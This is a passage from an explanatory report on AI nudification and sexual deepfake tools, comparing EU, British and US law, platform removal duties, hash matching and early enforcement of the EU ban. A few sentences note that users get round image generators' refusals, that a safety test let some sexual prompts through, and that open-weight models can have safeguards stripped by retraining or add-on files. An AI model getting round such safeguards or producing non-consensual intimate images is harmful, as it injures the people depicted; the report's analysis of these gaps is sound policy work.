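effect = posts in the deepfake section − weighted average of posts in the other sections

Afterwards, the deepfake section of one site received 737 more posts a week than this estimate. A section for AI-generated images on the second site received 103 more, and a request board on the third received 3,294 more. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for sexual deepfakes, mostly of private individuals.

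Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved instead of falling. Their data clearly show that it didn't fall on these sites, but they are weaker evidence that it moved. The closed forum had received about 49,000 posts in seven years, or roughly 130 a week, so its former users would have had to become far more active to account for the increase. On the first site, the rise also began before either event. Image generators were improving throughout the period, which would increase posting about deepfakes but not about other pornography, so the comparison can't separate that growth from the effect of the closure. The study also doesn't count viewers. If people moved to places that are harder to find, the audience may have shrunk even as posting grew.

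Sellers can also move to mainstream websites. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of AI-generated sexual content on a general freelance site, and 83% of them advertised features that could be used to make deepfakes. Some sellers offered to train a custom model.

Displacement is easiest when a measure removes something easily replaced, such as a domain, an account or a single app. Operators are harder to replace, and ISD found that small groups of linked operators often run many of the sites and share hosting and branding. Companies could therefore share what they know about an operator and remove all its sites, apps and advertisements together. Banning an operator still fails if it can return under another name. Meta says it banned the operator behind the 400 apps and domains in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026), but similar advertisements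 were still appearing when WIRED finished its investigation. Bouchaud found that the network had bought tens of thousands of advertisements under false payer names, which a reliable identity check on advertisers might have prevented.

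## Laws against the tools and duties to remove the images

A company that bans the operator of a nudification tool can remove the tool only from its own services. Legislators can outlaw the whole business, as the European Union and Britain both did in 2026. Other laws apply to the person who makes an image or to the platform that carries it.

Suppose a man uses an app to make a nude picture of a colleague and posts it on a social network. A law against making such images can punish him only if the police identify him. A law against supplying the tools can shut down the app before other customers use it. A removal duty can get the picture off the network within days, even if nobody learns who made it. The table compares the main rules on NCII of adults.

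| Who the law applies to | European Union | England and Wales | United States (federal law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of an image | National criminal law, with some common offences due by June 2027 | Crime to make, request or share one without consent | Crime to publish one or threaten to, but not to make one |
| Supplier of a tool | Ban since 2 December 2026 | Crime since 29 June 2026 | Outside the Take It Down Act |
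| Platform | Must act on reports, with no fixed deadline | Must remove within 48 hours | Must remove within 48 hours |

The law on CSAM is older and stricter. For example, the guide *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that in England and Wales it is illegal to possess or distribute these images however they were made, and that a separate offence covers cartoons and drawings.

### What the EU has banned

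EU law used to treat deepfakes mainly as a matter of privacy and transparency. Michael McNamara, one of the members of the European Parliament who led work on the new rules, spoke of a perceived "lacuna in the law", according to Euronews (2026). Parliament approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57, as Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) then added two entries to Article 5 of the AI Act, the list of prohibited practices. They cover AI systems that generate or manipulate:

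- realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the explicit consent described earlier;
- CSAM, unless national law recognises a legitimate reason, such as a police investigation or a test of the system's safeguards.

The regulation's recitals (introductory notes) define intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts or nipples. The ban does not cover a picture that shows neither these parts nor sexual activity, even if the picture is partly nude. Many of the images that made Grok notorious showed women in bikinis, so the ban would not have applied to them. The EU's definition of CSAM also focuses on sexual conduct and sexual organs, which may leave out some sexualised pictures of girls in swimwear.

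An image counts as "realistic" if the person looks real, even if the scene does not. The ban therefore covers a lifelike nude of a politician standing on the moon but not a cartoon of the same politician, so most satire is unaffected.

The ban on intimate images has an exception for edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of a sexual act. The European Union lists brightening a picture, adding a heading and changing the background as examples. An ordinary editor therefore does not become a banned product when someone uses it to make such edits to an existing nude. But a new background can do harm, for instance by making a leaked nude look as if it was taken in the woman's office. The exception does not apply to CSAM.

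Face-swap apps are a harder case. When an app puts a woman's face on an existing nude, the better reading is that it generates a new image of her, and she was not exposed in the old one. The recitals support this reading, because they treat an image as realistic even if the body doesn't match the person's real appearance. But a supplier might argue that the swap exposes no more of the body than the original image did. Most of the face-swap apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested had no safeguard against nude images, so the Commission would do well to settle the point in its guidelines.

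### Who counts as a user

Under the AI Act, a *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses an AI system. Deployers break the new rule only if they use the system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A designer whose photo-editing software unexpectedly produces a nude has not broken the rule, even if the software's supplier should have prevented the result.

Stanciuc writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. That seems too broad, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for a personal, non-professional activity. A business that sells nude pictures of people to order is a deployer, but a man who makes one of his colleague at home probably isn't, so whether he can be punished depends on national criminal law.

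A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to fabricate a sexually explicit image of someone without consent and then make it accessible to the public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Someone who makes such an image but keeps it private may fall outside both the directive's offence and the AI Act, although individual countries can pass stricter laws.

### When a supplier breaks the ban

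Companies that put an AI system on the market or into service, which the AI Act calls providers, break the ban in either of two situations:

1. The system's intended purpose is to generate the prohibited material.
2. The system makes that material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

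A nudification app is unlawful because of its purpose alone. Renaming it a photo editor would not change that, because undressing people would still be a foreseeable and reproducible result. Hiding the function from app store reviewers would not change it either, since an operator that builds a concealed sexual image generator plainly intends people to use it. A specialised service for consenting adults could remain lawful, but under the recitals it should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent, and a tick box would hardly be enough.

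A general image editor has many lawful purposes, so its provider depends on its safeguards. After Grok, no company can plausibly claim that requests to undress people are unforeseeable. What counts as reproducible is less clear. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.5 Sunburst, about one in 193 sexual prompts produced a forbidden picture. One accidental success among 193 different prompts hardly seems reproducible, but a prompt that works every time does, so providers should repeat the successful attempts instead of reporting only an average. Köver (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of people but that users can get round the blocks.

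According to Köver, if an editor fails the test, the ban applies to the part of the system that generates the prohibited content. A provider could therefore stop the product from editing photographs of people and keep selling the rest.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. If a model produces realistic nudes of people as soon as someone downloads and runs it, the developer may be responsible for releasing it without safeguards. If a user has to retrain it first, the developer's responsibility depends on whether retraining is a "significant technical modification". An engineer might say it is, because retraining changes the weights, but it takes only a few clicks to load an add-on file that someone else has trained, and model-sharing sites have offered thousands of these files.

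Köver explains that someone who deliberately alters an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is also liable, with the altered version treated as a new system. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned that holding developers liable for every conceivable misuse would stifle open research and strengthen the largest companies. Shifting liability to the modifier addresses that concern, but the modifier may be an anonymous uploader whom no authority can find.

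It is also unclear whether the ban reaches a bare file of weights. The ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. The Next Web argues that banning an app leaves the underlying capability available. It cites an AI Forensics audit of Spaces, small applications that people run on Hugging Face's site, in which only 3% moderated their own output. The argument is right about downloadable weights, but a Space has an interface and runs for anyone who opens it, so its creator looks much like the provider of any other app.

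Even with these gaps, the test gives developers a legal reason to filter sexual images out of training data or remove the concept from the model before release. The European Union lists data cleaning among the possible safeguards, alongside refusal training, checks on requests and outputs, limits on use and ways to report abuse. These measures determine what a model does at release, but they offer limited protection once somebody retrains it.

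### The dispute over "reasonable and adequate"

In March, during negotiations, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) criticised the required safeguards as vague. The final text is more detailed but does not fully answer this criticism. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but the recitals allow measures that match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

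These are different standards. The filter in the earlier example cuts a user's success rate from one in two to one in twenty. A company could call it a success under the recitals, since a tenfold reduction in likelihood might be sufficient. A regulator could call it a failure under the article, because a user who keeps trying will still succeed before long, so the filter doesn't reliably prevent anything.

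One argument for leaving the wording open is that a fixed list of measures would soon be out of date, and companies could satisfy it without protecting anyone. A standard tied to the state of the art becomes stricter as the technology improves. The recitals also tie expectations to what a provider can control, so a company with a hosted service is expected to follow up misuse in ways that the developer of a downloaded model cannot.

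The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Such guidelines don't bind the courts, but companies and national authorities will rely on them. They would be most useful if they described how to test a safeguard: which kinds of request to try, how many times, with what photographs, and how to count the failures. Regulators could then at least compare different companies' claims to have "adequate" protection.

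### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. Jarovsky points out that for small and medium-sized firms the limit is the lower of the two figures, so a nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000.

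A fine of seven per cent of annual turnover is less than one month's revenue, so it may not deter a firm that exists to sell the banned product. An order to leave the market would hurt such a firm far more, if an authority could enforce it. The fines are a much greater threat to big general-purpose services, which have European offices and assets.

National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce the ban together. In Germany, the national authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms and energy networks. It received more than 40 new positions for its work on AI, according to a Tagesspiegel report that Köver cites. People and organisations can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

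The Commission is also using the Digital Services Act to press the businesses that bring customers to these apps. On 2 December it formally asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta whether they had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they do to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. This may achieve more than pursuing each small operator, because the four services are easy to find and cannot afford to leave Europe.

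### British offences

British law deals more directly with the person who makes an image. Sharing an intimate photograph or film without consent became an offence under the Online Safety Act on 31 January 2024, according to the College of Policing's *Sharing photographs or film of people in an intimate state*. The offence includes pictures that only appear to show the person. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of creating such a picture and asking someone else to create one. The solicitor Helen Holder explains that the law calls it a "purported intimate image", meaning one that appears to be a photograph or film of an adult in an intimate state. A man who secretly makes a nude of his colleague therefore commits an offence even if he never shares it.

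Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it a crime, from 29 June 2026, to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which is broad enough to include a file of weights. The British offence therefore avoids the EU's uncertainty over models and systems.

Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier provided the tool for this use. They need not prove what the supplier intended. A court could look at an app's advertisements, its templates and what it does when someone uploads an ordinary photograph. The supplier of a general editor that was hard to misuse would have a good answer to the charge, but the supplier of an app that sold "undressing" credits would have none.

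A supplier can escape conviction by proving that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make images without consent. "All" seems stricter than the EU's "reasonable and adequate", since a prosecutor could point to one cheap and effective check that the supplier left out. But the phrase is no more precise, and the maximum penalty is three years in prison, so a small developer may worry more about its meaning than about a European fine.

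Directors and managers are also guilty if the company commits the offence with their consent or connivance, so they cannot simply let one company pay a fine and start another. The offence also applies abroad to British nationals and to companies formed under British law, but British authorities cannot in practice prosecute a foreign operator with no British connection.

The law protects internet companies that only transmit data. It also protects a site that stores a user's file, if the site didn't know the file was a generator of this kind and removes it promptly on finding out. Model-sharing sites therefore have to respond to credible reports but don't have to inspect every upload, which leaves much of the searching to researchers and campaigners.

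The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives chief officers of police ten pages of guidance on the offence. It appeared on 15 October, three and a half months after the offence took effect. The guidance is non-statutory and does not change the law.

The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a separate offence in the same Act for tools for making CSAM, which also covers possessing them. The offence for adult images does not cover possession, so someone who has only downloaded a nudification tool has not committed a crime under section 99. The factsheet also says that people who run or moderate websites for sharing CSAM will commit an offence.

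### The American Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish or threaten to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It covers both photographs and fakes. The maximum prison sentence for publication is two years if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. For an image of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person publishing it intended or caused harm and that the image was not a matter of public concern.

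Making an image in private is not an offence under the Act. The Act covers a fake only if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic picture. A defendant might therefore argue that it does not cover a crude fake, or one with a large label across it, even though the victim could suffer much of the same humiliation.

The Act's removal duty began a year later, on 19 May 2026. It applies to websites and apps whose main function is to let users share content, and to sites that regularly publish NCII. It excludes email and internet access providers. The depicted person, or someone acting for her, sends a signed request that identifies the picture, states in good faith that she did not consent and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

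The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, enforces this duty and can seek financial penalties. The depicted person cannot sue a platform under the Act for missing the deadline. The Act also does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how fast they respond, which makes compliance hard for outsiders to measure. American authorities have also seized sites that hosted deepfakes, according to The Next Web.

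Two bills in Congress would fill other gaps. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed in January 2026, would let people sue anyone who shares a sexual deepfake of them or makes one intending to share it. Damages would start at $150,000, but victims could collect only if they could identify the maker and the maker had money. The NO FAKES Act would give people a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. It would also allow claims against suppliers of products designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas, so it comes closer to the European and British rules on tools.

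### How a picture comes down

Victims usually have to start the removal process themselves by finding the picture, reporting it to each site that carries it and checking whether it has gone. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) criticises the EU's system for relying on victims in this way. It adds that the system's strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the material is on small sites, many of them offshore.

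They searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for such material. They found 46 women and four men "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes, which they describe as one in six of the women. But only eight of the members, all women, appeared in manipulated images online at the time, about 3% of the women in the Parliament. Others were named on pages that put links to nudification tools beside their biographies or portraits, or in old search results for content that may never have existed.

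Search engines still listed pages about 26 members even though the websites hosting them no longer existed, in some cases because authorities had seized them. Shultz and colleagues propose that search engines drop every result for a domain once authorities seize it. This would take little effort and would not require the victims to do anything.

Hash lists reduce the number of reports a victim has to make. StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets adults select a picture on their own phone or computer. The software calculates a perceptual hash on the device and sends only the hash, so nobody at the charity sees the picture. Participating companies compare the hash with images on their services and decide under their own rules whether to remove a match. NCMEC runs a similar service for people under 18, called Take It Down, which shares its name with the Take It Down Act.

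Hash matching has three practical limits. The victim needs a copy of the picture, which she may not have if she has only heard about it from classmates or colleagues. The hash has no effect on sites that don't take part. And someone with a nudification tool can quickly generate another picture from the same photograph, which the hash will not match. The method works best against the repeated circulation of one image, which is a large part of the problem for victims of leaked photographs but less so for victims of generated images.

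According to Digital Watch, the British government plans to make one report enough to have an image removed from all platforms, and to use hash matching or a similar method to block later uploads. Ministers also intend to issue guidance on blocking access to sites outside the reach of British law that refuse to comply. In 2025, Ofcom consulted on adding hash matching for intimate images to its codes of practice, which already recommended it for CSAM. In 2026, it brought its decision forward.

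Shultz and colleagues note that by October 2026 both the United States and Britain had a 48-hour limit for removing AI-generated NCII, while no EU law set a fixed deadline. Two days is much better than three weeks, but a picture posted on a Friday evening can reach a whole school by Monday. A deadline also starts only when somebody reports the picture, so it doesn't help during the weeks or months when the victim doesn't know the picture exists.

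### Whether reports and laws have worked

In 2024, before the United States required platforms to remove such images, Qiwei and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on reporting, the audit of X mentioned in the discussion of Grok. They posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented women and reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright violations. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the others in more than three weeks.

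With 25 images in each group, chance cannot explain such a difference. Allowing for the small sample, the true removal rate for nudity reports was probably no higher than about 11%. The most likely explanation is that American copyright law protects a platform from liability for its users' uploads only if it removes them promptly after a valid complaint. No comparable federal rule applied to NCII in 2024, so X risked little by ignoring a nudity report.

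Copyright is a poor substitute for a duty to remove images. A woman may own the copyright in a selfie, but she usually doesn't own it in a photograph someone else took, and her claim over a fake made from it is uncertain. A copyright complaint can also reveal her name and contact details to the person who posted the image. The Take It Down Act lets people request removal without owning the copyright. Researchers could now repeat the experiment to see whether the Act has changed what platforms do, though the original covered only one platform and its results may not have been typical at the time.

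The evidence on whether the law reduces activity is less encouraging. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that activity did not fall on three forums after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act and the best-known deepfake site closed. Both events were in spring 2025, a year before platforms had to remove images within 48 hours. The study therefore cannot show what happens when an agency fines a platform or prosecutors regularly charge the people who post.

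### When platforms remove the wrong picture

A short deadline also encourages platforms to remove lawful pictures. Suppose that a platform receives a report with a probability *p* of being valid. If it wrongly keeps the picture, it faces a penalty *F*. If it wrongly removes the picture, it loses *C*, perhaps a little goodwill from one user. A platform that cares only about its own costs will remove the picture whenever:

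*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If ignoring a valid report carried a $50,000 penalty and removing the image lost the platform $5 (both figures are invented), removal would be cheaper whenever the report had more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being valid. Checking the report carefully would cost more than complying. In reality, most violations will not lead to a penalty, so the incentive is weaker, but it still favours removal.

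People could misuse the Act's removal provision. A harasser could report videos that an adult performer published willingly and depends on for her income, and a politician could report an embarrassing but lawful picture. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American group that supports victims of image abuse and had long campaigned for a federal offence, warned about misuse of the provision. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, and it does not require them to offer the person who posted it an appeal.

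If 15 services use the same hash list, one wrong entry can cause all of them to remove a lawful picture. StopNCII cannot check entries against the pictures because, to protect victims' privacy, it never receives them. Companies can reduce the risk by having a person look at the first match for each new hash before blocking the rest.

The EU's rules are slower but fairer to the person who posted the picture. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform generally has to give that person its reasons for a removal and, unless it is a small company, a way to contest it. The two approaches are compatible, since a platform could hide a reported picture at once, tell the person who posted it and restore it if the report proves false. Losing a video for three days would cost a performer some income, but a victim whose picture stays up that long cannot get back the copies others have made.

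### The first days of the EU ban

On the afternoon of 2 December 2026, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU and operating without meaningful safeguards. The tenth, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) attributes these findings to the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. Green members of the European Parliament commissioned the research.

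Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member who has herself been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". Her warning is fair, but it is too early to judge enforcement. Regulators need time to investigate a company before they can order it to stop, and some of the authorities are new. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, set up its AI Office only five months before the ban took effect. Still, companies had known since July what would become illegal, and nine of these ten evidently did not expect quick consequences.

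The ten sites received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One customer may account for many visits, but the figures provide a baseline from before the ban. If enforcement works, visits from the EU should fall much faster than visits from elsewhere. Researchers who repeat the count will have to include any replacement domains and allow for customers in the EU who hide their location to reach a site that blocks them.
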